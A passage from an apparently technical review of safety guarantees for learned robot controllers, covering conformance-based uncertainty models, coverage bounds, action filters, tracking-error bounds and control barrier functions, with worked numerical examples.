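The first baseline, which Lützow and colleagues call Ablation, fits the scaling factors to some of the traces, then multiplies all the factors by one number chosen so that the sets cover enough of the remaining traces. The other, Residual box, puts a box around the nominal model's prediction errors and rescales it in the same way. The baselines' average coverage was also within about a percentage point of the guaranteed values, but their coverage varied more from one data set to the next. For reachset conformance on the quadrotor, every ConfID model covered at least 90% of new test cases. Ablation fell below 90% in up to 12 of the 50 repetitions and Residual box in up to 16, probably because their final rescaling depended on only 12 traces. Residual box's sets were also about 30% wider on the quadrotor when fitted for trace conformance.

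ConfID is fast enough for an engineer to repeat the fit whenever new recordings arrive. On an Apple M5 Pro, fitting 200 quadrotor traces of 20 steps took about 5 seconds for trace conformance and 98 seconds for reachset conformance. Reachset conformance, the weaker relation, is slower because it needs a separate explanation for every time step, so each trace has 2,220 unknowns instead of 206. This difference in speed is another reason to make trace conformance the default. The slowest fit for the KUKA arm took 11 seconds.

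The arm exposed a weakness in the correction for linearisation. The arm's friction model contains the term tanh(20 × speed), which switches from nearly −1 to nearly 1 as a joint reverses. ConfID bounds the linearisation error using the sharpest curvature in the range of possible speeds. If the speed is uncertain by 0.2 rad/s around zero, the bound is about 6, even though the term always stays between −1 and 1. This large bound widens the range of possible speeds at the next step, which makes the next bound even larger, and after a few steps the bound grows without limit.

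This happened with the simulation-conformant models whenever Lützow and colleagues ran them for several steps, so they report the linearised model's coverage for those tests instead. It also happened in one of the 50 repetitions for reachset and trace conformance, and they left that repetition out of the averages. They had already removed the uncertainty in the motor torques for those two relations because it would have caused the same problem. An arm that often stops and reverses, as most do, needs a tighter error bound or a proof based on the linearised model.

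### What coverage means for a longer run

Coverage applies to one whole test case, which for the KUKA arm is half a second of motion from an accurately measured starting state. A minute contains 120 such cases. If the model covers each with 98% probability, and the cases are independent, it covers the whole minute with a probability of 0.98¹²⁰, or about 9%. On average, 2.4 of the 120 cases fall outside the model.

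The failures are probably not independent, since a warm gearbox stays warm for the next half second. They would then bunch together and more minutes would have none, but the average would still be 2.4 per minute.

Covering a whole minute with 99% probability, without assuming independence, requires a failure probability of at most 0.01/120 per half second. With seven scaling factors, the first bound then requires about 84,000 independent test cases, or nearly 12 hours of recording. An engineer could instead fit the model to about 700 runs of a full minute each, which also takes nearly 12 hours. But the model would then have to predict a minute ahead without a new measurement, and its reachable sets would probably become too wide to be useful.

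A run can leave the covered range without causing an accident. The arm might end up 1 mm outside its reachable set, where the proof no longer applies, and still hit nothing because nothing is nearby. If the proof rules out collisions for everything the model allows, the collision probability in a test case is at most the probability that the model fails to cover that case, and is usually far lower. How much lower depends on when the coverage failures happen. A car that leaves its model's range when it skids is more likely to be in a bend than on an empty straight, so an engineer shouldn't assume that coverage failures and obstacles are unrelated.

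### A new policy visits new states

Like the statistical tests in the previous section, the coverage bounds require recordings that resemble later use. Training a better policy with the fitted model changes that use, since the new policy may fly faster, turn later or brake harder than the old one did in any recording. The bound is then guaranteed only for runs of the old policy, which the new one has replaced.

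Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with their arm, even though their policy was a feedback controller with only two adjustable numbers per joint. They had tuned this controller by hand and used it to record the 33 minutes of data. They then searched for the controller that kept the modelled joint closest to its planned path. For the first joint, the search using the model without delays gave a position gain 25 times the original. The real arm became unstable with gains found this way. When they added the new recordings to the data, the uncertainty grew so large that no controller could meet the motor limits.

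All the original test cases had conformed to that model, but they contained too little of the behavior that delays cause at high gains, and reachset conformance doesn't transfer stability anyway. An optimiser is particularly likely to find such gaps, because a model that omits a physical limit makes actions beyond that limit look good.

How much a new policy weakens the guarantee depends on how far it departs from the old one. If no kind of test case becomes more than r times as common, the failure probability grows by at most a factor of r. With 99% coverage and r = 5, at least 95% remains. If the new policy produces test cases that never occurred under the old one, r is infinite and there is no bound. The bound also assumes that the machine responds to each test case as before. This may not hold for a simplified model, because the new policy can change conditions the model leaves out, such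 as whether a walking robot is steady when it gets a command.

One remedy is to record a wide range of motion from the start. Liu and colleagues drove their arm to random targets at random speeds and accelerations. This makes r smaller for many later policies, although some of the recordings cover motions that no policy will use. The recordings also can't cover every motion, because deliberately making an arm unstable is dangerous for the arm and its operator.

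They also proposed a loop:

1. Fit several models of different complexity and find the best controller for each.
2. Run each controller on the robot and record what happens.
3. If the new recordings conform to the model, stop. Otherwise, add them to the data and repeat.

With both the delays and the speed filter in the model, the loop stopped after one round for all six joints. With only the delays, two joints needed a second round, which raised the limit on one joint's acceleration disturbance from 4.7 to 6.6 rad/s². A learned policy has thousands of parameters instead of two, so it may need many more rounds.

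The loop ends with a model that fits the latest recordings, but the coverage bounds don't apply to it directly because the data come from several controllers, each of which depends on earlier data. Checking coverage properly requires fresh runs with both the policy and the model fixed. If 300 independent runs all conform to the model, coverage is at least 99% with 95% confidence, since a model with lower coverage would pass less than 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). This result no longer applies if the policy is retrained afterwards.

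A third approach is to update the old uncertainty set. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) require the new set to cover the new recordings and to contain the old set scaled by a factor λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 keeps everything the model covered before, while λ = 0 discards the old data, which suits a machine that has changed completely. They tried λ = 0.99 on a car brake after doubling a gain in its pressure controller. The old model missed part of the faster rise in pressure. The updated model covered it, with the limit on one uncertainty rising from 1.30 to 1.71 and the limit on another from 0.27 to 0.73.

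But they had only one recording of the changed brake, and the coverage bounds are uninformative unless there are more recordings than scaling factors. They suggest enlarging the uncertainty by a margin based on engineering judgment until new recordings are available, and state that this margin has no statistical guarantee. For a new policy, such a margin could make the first cautious runs safer, and the recordings from those runs could then replace it.

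### Building a model from parts

A model of a whole machine requires recordings of the whole machine. These recordings may not exist yet, or may be expensive to repeat after every change. The brake study's main result is that reachset-conformant models of the parts combine into a reachset-conformant model of the whole. The parts can be connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, as long as the feedback uses only earlier outputs.

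When components are connected in series, the argument proceeds one component at a time. Suppose a motor's model allows every torque that the real motor can produce. The arm's model then receives a set of torques that includes the real one, so its reachable set includes the arm's real position. The same reasoning applies to a feedback loop, one time step at a time.

This result is consistent with the earlier pendulum example, in which a policy that reacted to the angle could break a proof based on reachset conformance. It holds because the calculation gives the policy every combination of outputs that the sets allow, including sequences that the model could never produce in a single run. For the pendulum, these include the swing from 2° to −2° that triggers full torque, which a program that simulates only the model's own runs would miss. Including all the combinations keeps the proof valid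 but makes the sets larger.

The coverage bounds combine too. The whole model can fail only if at least one part fails, so its failure probability is at most the sum of the parts' failure probabilities. With the same number of recordings n for each part, the expected coverage is at least 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + …)/(n + 1), the same bound as when all the scaling factors are fitted together. But each part's recordings have to resemble the conditions that part operates under inside the machine. Bench recordings of a motor following smooth commands may not meet this requirement if a learned policy sends it jerky ones. The problem of the changing policy therefore applies to every part that the policy affects.

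Lützow and colleagues fitted two models to the brake. One uses a small neural network to predict the actual pressure from the commanded pressure, and the other predicts the braking torque from the actual pressure. Combined, they covered all eight recorded stops, on dry, wet and corroded discs, although their sets were wider than those of a single model fitted to the whole brake. Lützow and colleagues say eight stops are enough to demonstrate the method but far too few for a useful guarantee. The whole-brake model had six scaling factors fitted to six of the stops, which guarantees an expected coverage of at least 14%. The two-part model has 21 scaling factors, which puts the bound below zero.

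## Filtering the policy's actions with the conformant model

A learned policy can output a bad action in a state that its training didn't include, and retraining can change its output in any state. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) describes two ways to guard against this with a model. Offline verification proves in advance that the policy is safe from every state the machine may be in. Such a proof is infeasible for many autonomous vehicles, and every policy update requires a new one. Online verification determines at each step which actions are safe from the machine's current state.

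An action filter checks the policy's actions online, letting each one through if the model shows it to be safe and changing it otherwise. Engineers can retrain the policy without changing the filter, as long as the model's uncertainty still covers the machine's behavior under the new policy.

### Checking a single action

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall. Its brakes nominally slow it at 4 m/s², but the recorded data allow for as little as 3 m/s². Stopping from speed v at a deceleration b takes v²/(2b) metres. The filter predicts the state that the policy's action would lead to and checks whether the vehicle could still stop from there. Here, the action would leave the vehicle 2.0 m from the wall:

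| Speed after the action | Nominal stopping distance | Worst-case stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m/s | 1.13 m | 1.50 m |
| 3.5 m/s | 1.53 m | 2.04 m |

At 3.0 m/s, the action passes with either model. At 3.5 m/s, it passes with the nominal model, but under the conformant model the vehicle might need 4 cm more room to stop than it has, so the filter blocks the action. If the brakes really achieve only 3 m/s², a vehicle with a filter that uses the nominal model hits the wall at 0.5 m/s.

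Blocking an action only helps if the machine has a safe alternative. The vehicle has one because its previous action passed the same check, so full braking from its current state is still enough. Krasowski and colleagues turn this idea into a proof. Call an action verified if every next state that the model allows is safe and itself has at least one verified action. Call a state verified if it is safe and has a verified action. The proof is by induction:

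- The machine starts in a verified state, so the filter has at least one verified action to use.
- Suppose the machine is in a verified state at step k. The filter applies a verified action, so every next state that the model allows is safe and verified. The model is conformant, so the machine's real next state is one of these. The machine is therefore also in a verified state at step k + 1.

The machine therefore stays safe at every step. (If the run has a fixed length, its last state only has to be safe.)

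The definition of a verified action refers to itself, so a filter needs another way to find these actions. It can use a control invariant set computed in advance. From every state in such a set, some action keeps the machine inside it under every allowed disturbance. For the vehicle, the set contains all states with v² ≤ 6d, where d is the distance to the wall. Full braking reduces v² by at least 6 for every metre travelled, while 6d falls by exactly 6, so the condition still holds. At 2.0 m from the wall, this condition limits the speed to 3.46 m/s.

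The other way is to predict further ahead. The filter follows the policy's action with a plan, such as braking to a stop, and checks that the whole reachable set is safe and ends somewhere the machine can stay.

The filter starts from a new measurement at every step, so the model has to cover every step from every measured state, as simulation conformance requires. The filter also has to account for measurement error. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 10 cm, the filter has to treat a measured distance of 2.0 m as 1.9 m, which lowers the speed limit to 3.38 m/s.

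A filter doesn't make up for a model that sometimes fails to cover the machine's behavior. But the proof can restart from any verified state, so an uncovered step does lasting harm only if it takes the machine out of the verified set.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort filters by how they change an action. Suppose the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², but the only verified actions are braking at 2 to 4 m/s².

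Action replacement substitutes a verified action that need not be close to the policy's. A failsafe controller might brake at 4 m/s², while random sampling might pick any value between 2 and 4. Action projection picks the verified action closest to the policy's, here braking at 2 m/s². This usually requires solving an optimisation problem at every step.

Action masking stops the policy from choosing an unverified action. If a policy chooses between accelerating, coasting and braking with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and accelerating isn't verified, masking raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the policy's whole output range to fit the verified range. Their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre, so it wouldn't work for a vehicle that has to brake.

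Projection picks the closest verified action, which usually lies on the edge of the verified set, and taking it often leaves the machine with few verified actions. Krasowski and colleagues found that a few unsafe outputs in a row could quickly make the set very small.

The filter can also run during training, which makes it possible to train on a real machine. When the filter changes an action, the training algorithm can credit the reward either to the action the machine carried out or to the policy's own action. If it credits the policy's own action, it can also subtract a penalty from the reward.

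### How the filters compare

Krasowski and colleagues compared the filters on two simulated tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and holding a drone at a fixed point in a vertical plane. The pendulum's state has two variables and the drone's has six. All the filters used the same control invariant set, so they differed only in how they changed actions.

The experiments used five algorithms to train policies, with ten random seeds for each algorithm. Two were versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with a fixed list of actions. PPO learns only from runs of the current policy, while the other three algorithms, TD3, SAC and DQN, also reuse older experience.

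None of the filtered policies violated a constraint during or after training, which is good evidence that the filters worked as the proof requires. But because the simulated disturbances came from the same range that the filters assumed, the result is not evidence of transfer to a physical machine.

The table gives results for four of the algorithms on the drone task, over 30 test episodes. Rewards closer to zero are better. The second number is the violation rate for the unfiltered policy and, for filtered policies, the share of steps on which the filter changed the action.

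| Algorithm | No filter | Replacement by sampling | The same, with penalty | Projection | The same, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86; 94% | −0.39; 23% | −0.28; 10% | −0.31; 47% | −0.33; 44% |
| PPO, fixed list | −0.11; 0% | −0.13; 2% | −0.11; 0% | −0.34; 46% | −0.24; 2% |
| TD3 | −0.90; 95% | −0.19; 12% | −0.21; 13% | −0.25; 26% | −0.22; 26% |
| SAC | −0.88; 96% | −0.15; 5% | −0.15; 5% | −0.20; 52% | −0.19; 49% |

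Averaged over the five algorithms, replacement by sampling earned more reward than projection or masking and relied less on the filter. Masking was less consistent. With masking, TD3 earned −0.16, its best result with any filter, but continuous PPO earned only −0.43.

The penalty also helped on average, but mostly with PPO. It made almost no difference with SAC, and TD3 did slightly worse with it when the filter used replacement. A penalty can backfire if the policy learns to avoid interventions by not doing the task.

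Crediting the reward to the filter's replacement action was a bad choice for PPO. The filter still replaced 82% to 86% of the trained policies' actions, probably because PPO is designed to learn from actions that the policy itself chose. Such a policy depends on the filter for most of its actions, so an engineer should check the intervention rate as well as the reward.

The unfiltered PPO policies with a fixed list of actions had no violations in the 30 test episodes and earned as much reward as the best filtered policy. The filter may still be necessary, because 30 episodes without a violation are compatible with violations in nearly 10% of episodes overall.

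Krasowski and colleagues suggest failsafe replacement with a penalty, which is simple to build and was among the best performers. They advise against projection unless the engineer already has a suitable optimisation problem, because small numerical errors often left projection without a solution.

### Simulation-gap functions

If the model's uncertainty has the same size everywhere, the filter has to treat a slow vehicle as if it could make errors that only occur at high speed. A simulation-gap function instead lets the size of the error depend on the state and the input. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, use one to describe the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator with random noise:

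|average next state in the simulator − next state in the model| ≤ γ(state, input)

They find a γ for each state variable from data:

1. Choose sample states close enough together that every possible state is within a distance ε of one.
2. From each sample state and for each allowed input, run the model once and the simulator 1,000 times, for a single time step. Record the difference between the model's result and the simulator's average.
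3. Find the smallest function of a chosen form that is at least as large as every recorded difference, plus a margin for using averages of only 1,000 runs.
4. Add further margins for the states between the samples.

A controller can then treat the error as a disturbance of at most γ. The study's controller comes from an automatic design method instead of reinforcement learning, but a filter could use the bound in the same way.

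An earlier version of the method assumed that the simulator was deterministic. Sangeerth and colleagues tested a controller built with that version on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting state. With the new gap function, it had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The theorem behind the new controller gives a 95.95% guarantee that the average trajectory is safe, but this doesn't extend to individual trajectories.

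A bound on the mean error doesn't limit the error of a single run unless the variation between runs is also limited. Suppose a corridor's walls are 0.4 m from its center line on each side, and a robot drifts 0.5 m to the left in half of its runs and 0.5 m to the right in the other half. The average trajectory follows the center line, but every run hits a wall. The 95.95% is the confidence in the gap function, so it is not the share of runs without a collision. The proof establishes this confidence only for one state and input at a time, while a controller relies on the bound in every state it visits.

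The 1,000 clean runs are better evidence than the theorem. They show with 95% confidence that the collision probability is below 0.3%, though only from that starting state and in that simulator. For their second example, a pendulum, Sangeerth and colleagues show only the average of 1,000 runs, so readers can't tell whether any single run left the safe region.

The size of the gap is also hard to explain. For the TurtleBot's position, the gap is about 0.112 m per 0.01 s time step, but the robot can move only 0.01 m in that time. A controller that assumed a disturbance this large couldn't guarantee even to keep the robot in place. (The paper's formula and listed constants give about 0.022 m, still about twice as far as the robot can move.) Sangeerth and colleagues leave out the details of the controller's design, so it isn't clear how the controller handled this. Such a large allowance may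 have kept the robot far enough from the obstacles to absorb the random variation too.

Sangeerth and colleagues use a simulator in place of a physical robot, so they do not measure the gap between the simulated TurtleBot and a real one. They leave measuring it with real data to future work. Repeating their procedure on hardware would be impractical because it would take 441,000 trials for every sample state (1,000 runs for each of 441 inputs).

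### Checking a whole policy with conformal reachability

A filter needs a model that covers every step. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how likely a particular policy is to stay safe for K steps in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. They don't need the machine's equations, because they train a neural network to predict the next state and measure its prediction error.

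To do this, they run the policy 1,000 times and compare each run with the network's prediction from the same starting state. Conformal prediction, the method that Qin and colleagues used to compare systems, then gives an error margin for each step, so that a new run stays within all the margins with probability at least 1 − α. Next, they take N new starting states and predict K steps from each. A starting state passes if no unsafe state lies within the margins around its prediction. If a fraction p of them pass, then:

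P(safe for K steps) ≥ (p − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

The square root allows for testing only N starting states, and δ is the chance that this allowance is too small. Ma and colleagues use N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With these settings, the bound is at most about 0.83, even if every starting state passes. A stronger result needs a smaller α, which widens the margins, and a larger N, which only takes more computation.

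The theorem assumes that the margins hold with probability 1 − α from every starting state. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states, so the failures could be concentrated in the states that passed. Subtracting α from the fraction that passed, instead of multiplying that fraction by 1 − α, avoids the assumption. The difference is small when nearly all starting states pass. If the fraction is 0.97 and α is 0.1, subtracting gives 0.87 and multiplying gives 0.873.

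Ma and colleagues also trained the policy to make this bound hold for longer, and tested their method in seven simulated environments. In one, where a cart has to balance a pole, none of the five comparison methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (one second), while Ma and colleagues' method still guaranteed safety with high probability after 50 steps. On the drone tasks, two of the comparison methods also did well, but only because their drones had learned to barely move.

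The guarantee covers a short time and assumes that the policy observes the state perfectly. The engineer must also remeasure the error margins after any retraining. For a machine without a conformant model, though, the method is a practical way to compare policies before running them near people.

### Filters on real machines

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022), Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues tested a filter on an F1tenth car, a small-scale racing car. Their model of the car has five state variables and includes the inner-loop controller that regulates speed. They used conformance checking to derive the model's uncertainty sets from recordings of the real car.

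The filter computes one reachable set for all possible actions and keeps track of which action leads to which states. Each overlap between this set and an obstacle gives an inequality that a safe action must satisfy. An optimiser then finds the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies every inequality.

The policy was trained in simulation, without the filter, on four maps similar to the real course. On the real car, the unfiltered policy crashed into an obstacle, but with the filter the car avoided the obstacle and reached its goal. A test on one course with one obstacle is too small to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that every step from recordings to projection can work on a physical machine. The car's speed limit was only 0.5 m/s, and each projection took 0.14 seconds on average.

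The same filter reduced a policy's collisions from 10 to none in larger tests on 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The policy also reached its goal slightly more often with the filter, in 1,925 scenarios instead of 1,907. The guarantee assumed that the other drivers followed traffic rules.

On a drone task where the planned path crossed a forbidden region, a policy trained with a penalty for violations still entered the region. It also took 2 million training steps to converge, compared with 400,000 for a policy trained with the filter.

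Hardware tests like the F1tenth one are still uncommon in surveys of the field. Krasowski and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning and noted how few real-world applications there were. Krasowski later wrote that hardware tests had confirmed such methods can run in real time. This is fair for the F1tenth car, but a machine moving at 5 m/s would travel 0.7 m during an average projection.

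### When the filter fails

The proof shows that a machine that starts in a verified state always has a verified action, but in practice the filter may fail to find one. The optimiser can fail because of a rounding error, or a disturbance can exceed its assumed range. The filter may also not look far enough ahead. Suppose it only checks that the vehicle won't hit the wall in the next 0.5 seconds. A vehicle moving at 3.5 m/s, 2.0 m from the wall, passes this check because it travels only 1.75 m in that time. It is then 0.25 m from the wall but needs up to 2.04 m to stop.

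The basic filter of Kochdumper and colleagues has this limitation, since it guarantees safety only up to its planning horizon. They suggest requiring every plan to end with the machine stopped in a safe state, or adding a failsafe planner that takes over when the filter finds nothing. If every plan ends safely, the machine can finish the last verified plan whenever the filter fails to find a new one. But stopping isn't safe for every machine. A drone can't switch off its rotors in the air, and a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind.

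No filter can prevent every collision that other road users cause, so engineers often prove a weaker property, such as that the vehicle never causes a collision itself. They have to state this limit in the safety claim, or readers will assume that the claim rules out all collisions.

A filter can also be so restrictive that the machine is useless. Krasowski gives the example of a car at an urban intersection for which the only verifiable action is to stand still. Wide uncertainty sets are one cause. For example, if the recordings showed braking of only 1.5 m/s², the vehicle's speed limit at 2.0 m from the wall would fall from 3.46 to 2.45 m/s.

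Approximations in the computation also make the filter more conservative. The filter on the F1tenth car overestimated the reachable set, enlarged the obstacles to allow for uncertainty, and considered only plans with two constant sets of commands. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that finer calculations can make these errors as small as desired but take longer.

A high intervention rate is a warning sign, although it doesn't show whether the problem lies in the filter or the policy. In a simulated test with a drone in tunnels full of obstacles, the same filter changed the policy's action on 5,078 of 5,760 steps, or 88%.

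The calculation may also finish too late. At 3.0 m/s and 2.0 m from the wall, the vehicle has 0.5 m to spare, which it covers in 0.17 seconds. The projection took an average of 0.14 seconds on the F1tenth car, which would leave 8 cm, but a slower calculation could use up the whole margin.

To account for this, Kochdumper and colleagues suggest allotting a fixed time for the calculation, predicting every state the machine could be in when that time ends, and starting the check from those states. If the calculation takes longer, the machine keeps to its last verified plan. The allotted time should therefore cover slow calculations as well as average ones, but allotting more time makes the filter more cautious. If the vehicle holds its speed during an allotted 0.3 seconds, its speed limit at 2.0 m from the wall falls from 3.46 to 2.68 m/s.

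## Machines with too many dimensions to verify directly

The action filter on the F1tenth car used a model with five state variables. A quadruped with three motors per leg has 36 state variables, counting positions and speeds, which is far too many for some of the most rigorous ways of computing a safe set.

The work required for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The method usually lays a grid over the state space and works out, for each grid point, whether the controller can keep the machine safe against the worst disturbance. With ten points per axis, a model with three state variables has 1,000 grid points and one with twelve has 10¹². A computer that updates a million points per second would need about 12 days for a single pass over the larger grid, and the calculation takes many passes. Ten points per axis is also coarse, since points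 spanning a 10 m room would be more than a metre apart. Doubling the number per axis multiplies the work by 8 in three dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) describes whole-body models of legged robots as intractable for this method. A simulation-gap function needs samples that cover the whole state space, so the number of samples grows in the same way.

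Some reachability calculations avoid the grid, but a model with more dimensions still needs more data. Under Lützow and colleagues' first coverage bound, guaranteeing 95% expected coverage requires 20d − 1 traces, where d is the number of scaling factors. The table compares a simple uncertainty set, which has one factor per state variable, with a richer one that adds a factor for each pair of variables to describe disturbances that occur together.

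| State variables | Grid points, ten per axis | Traces, simple set | Traces, richer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 59 | 119 |
| 12 | 10¹² | 239 | 1,559 |
| 36 | 10³⁶ | 719 | 13,319 |

Engineers usually handle such machines by splitting the controller into layers. The policy works in a small model and outputs references, such as a speed or a pitch angle, which an inner-loop controller makes the machine follow. The safety proof then needs only the small model and a bound on how far the machine can deviate from it.

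### Enlarging obstacles by the tracking error

*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) computes this limit as a game between two players. The first player moves a planned point, within the small model's speed limits, to get as far from the machine as possible. The second controls the machine and tries to stay close. The tracking error bound is the largest distance the first player can force. The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains that the calculation uses the difference between the machine and the planned point, so the result doesn't depend on where they are.

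Suppose a planned point moves along a line at up to 1 m/s and can reverse instantly, while the robot following it can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². If both are moving right at 1 m/s and the point reverses, the robot needs one second to match its new velocity. In that second the robot moves 1 m relative to the point. A robot that started level with the point ends up 1 m away, but one that was trailing by 0.5 m ends up 0.5 m away on the other side. The best strategy is to trail by 0.5 m, which is also the tracking error bound. In general the bound is w²/a, where w is the point's top speed and a is the robot's acceleration limit. Doubling the point's speed raises the bound to 2 m. At the original speed, gusts that can cancel 0.5 m/s² of the robot's acceleration raise the bound from 0.5 m to 0.67 m.

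The engineer uses the bound by enlarging every obstacle by that distance. With arms 0.25 m long and a tracking error of up to 0.5 m, the drone in the first section would have to keep its planned point 0.75 m from the wall. The drone could then never reach its goal, so the engineer would have to move the goal or accept a weaker guarantee.

The bound covers every path the planned point can take, so it applies to a learned policy as well as to a conventional planner. It also still holds after retraining, as long as something keeps the references within the small model's limits. The coverage bounds for fitted models lack this advantage, because a new policy produces new test cases.

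Verification still requires solving the game for the full machine, and a ten-dimensional drone model would need 10¹⁰ grid points. But near hover, the drone's forward, sideways and vertical motions barely affect each other. Splitting them into models of four, four and two dimensions reduces the total to 20,100 points. A robot arm or a walking robot is harder to split because each joint's motion affects the others.

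Herbert and colleagues demonstrated the method with a ten-dimensional quadrotor model following a three-dimensional path. *FaSTrack* (2021), a later paper with the same main title, added a five-dimensional car model following a three-dimensional one and an eight-dimensional quadrotor model following a four-dimensional one. All three demonstrations in the 2021 paper were simulations. The paper leaves open how to tell in advance whether a given pair of models has a finite bound, and it lists sensing errors as future work.

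### Limiting how fast the machine approaches danger

The game allows the reference to jump at the worst possible moment, even right next to an obstacle. A smaller margin may be enough if the commands become gentler as the machine nears an obstacle. A control barrier function does this with a number h that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. If h is the distance to a wall, the controller may approach at a speed of at most b·h. With b = 1 per second, a robot 2 m from the wall may approach at 2 m/s, and one 0.5 m away at 0.5 m/s.

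A real robot won't match the commanded speed exactly. Suppose the speed error is at most c at the start and decays at a rate r, so that it is at most c·e^(−rt) after t seconds. Then:

dh/dt ≥ −b·h − c·e^(−rt)

Multiplying both sides by e^(bt) and integrating gives, for r > b:

h(t)·e^(bt) ≥ h(0) − c/(r − b)

The robot therefore never reaches the wall if it starts at least c/(r − b) away. With an initial speed error c of 0.6 m/s, r = 4 and b = 1, this distance is 0.2 m. If the robot tracks more slowly, with r = 1.5, it needs 1.2 m. If r is below b, the argument gives no guarantee, because the permitted approach speed changes faster than the robot can follow.

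*Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (2021) proved a result of this kind and suggests finding b by raising it gradually from zero. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (Molnar and Ames, 2023) extended the approach to small models with limits on their commands. It also allows for a speed error that never disappears, by making the controller more cautious. A parameter σ sets the extra caution, and the machine can go past the edge of the safe region by at most B/(4σb), where B is the square of the lasting speed error. With the paper's settings of σ = 0.1 m/s and b = 1 per second, a lasting error of 0.1 m/s lets the robot go at most 2.5 cm too far, and enlarging the obstacle by that much compensates.

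Molnar and Ames tested the method on a simulated Unitree A1 quadruped. Its full model has 36 state variables, while the small model treats it as a unicycle with only a floor position and a heading. The robot walked around an obstacle at a commanded 0.1 to 0.2 m/s. However, the proof assumes that the controller can always find a command that is cautious enough. They couldn't guarantee this after adding the extra caution, so their program can relax the safety condition at a high penalty. They also measured the tracking error in simulation, and would need to measure it again for a higher speed or a slippery floor.

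A related approach calculates the error with the simulation functions described earlier, as in *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (2024).

de Sa and Ames (2026), in *Lifting Safety Through Reduced-Order Model Architectures*, asked when a safe set of the small model extends to the full machine at all. For a bounded safe set that the small model never leaves, they found that the full system must return to that set after any small enough push, and that this is also sufficient. Their result requires no minimum tracking rate, so a slow inner loop doesn't rule out safety altogether. But it proves only that some safe region exists around the small model's behavior, without giving its size. An engineer who needs to know whether to leave 2 cm or 2 m still needs one of the quantitative bounds.

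### From tracking error to a probability

The bounds above suit a policy that has a hard guarantee in the small model. Constrained training provides at most a limit on the probability of a violation, and Rabiei and colleagues derive how much of that limit still holds on the full machine.

They divide the drone's state in two. The outer state is its position and velocity, and the inner state is its pitch and pitch rate. The inner state affects the outer one, but position and velocity don't affect how the drone turns. This one-way connection makes the drone a cascade. For a run of T steps, their theorem is:

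P(drone stays safe) ≥ 1 − δ − L·(e₀ + β·D)/(1 − α)

- δ is the limit on the expected number of unsafe steps in the training model.
- e₀ is the average difference between the inner state and its reference at the start.
- α is the fraction of the tracking error that remains after one step if the reference stays the same. It lies between 0 and 1.
- β is the error that each unit of change in the reference adds.
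- D is the expected total of all changes in the reference during the run.
- L measures how strongly an error in the inner state affects the probabilities of the next outer state.

The theorem defines L using the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An error of x in the inner state changes the distribution of the next outer state by at most L·x in this distance.

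The proof has five steps:

1. In the training model, the probability of a violation is at most δ, as the first section showed for undiscounted costs.
2. If the drone's pitch always matched its reference, the drone and the model would have the same probabilities for the next position and velocity. With an average tracking error of e_t at step t, these probabilities differ by at most L·e_t on average.
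3. Imagine running the drone and the model side by side, matching their random outcomes wherever possible. They separate at step t with probability at most L·e_t, so they separate at some point with probability at most L·(e₀ + e₁ + e₂ + …).
4. An initial error of e₀ shrinks to α·e₀, then α²·e₀, and so on, which adds up to at most e₀/(1 − α). A reference change of size s adds an error of β·s, which fades in the same way. All the errors together therefore add up to at most (e₀ + β·D)/(1 − α).
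5. The drone stays safe if the model's run is safe and the two never separate. Subtracting the probabilities of these two failures from 1 gives the theorem.

In step 2, the published proof instead defines the mismatch as the worst case over all states and references, then uses the average tracking error as its bound, but an average can't bound a worst case. Averaging the mismatch over the drone's runs, as above, repairs the proof without changing the result, but e_t and D then have to describe the full drone under the policy. Values from the training model may be too low, because a policy may correct its commands more often when the drone lags behind them.

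With δ = 0.025, L = 0.5, α = 0.8, β = 0.1, e₀ = 0 and D = 0.5, the probability of staying safe is at least 1 − 0.025 − 0.125 = 0.85. With D = 5 and the other values unchanged, the lower bound is −0.275, which is useless because a probability can't be negative.

Small changes in the command can quickly add up to a large D. Suppose D counts only pitch, in radians. A drone that tilts 10° forward to speed up, 10° back to brake, and then levels out changes its reference by a total of 40°, or 0.70 radians, which lowers the guarantee to 0.80. A policy whose command jitters by 1° at each of 200 steps reaches D = 3.5, which lowers the guarantee to 0.10, although such small errors might largely cancel out in flight. Smoothing the commands before they reach the inner loop reduces D, but the policy has to train with the same smoothing.

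An engineer who knows how much the transfer will reduce the safety probability can compensate with a stricter training limit. For example, if the last term is 0.04 and the drone needs a safety probability of 0.95, training has to achieve δ = 0.01.

### What the drone experiment tested

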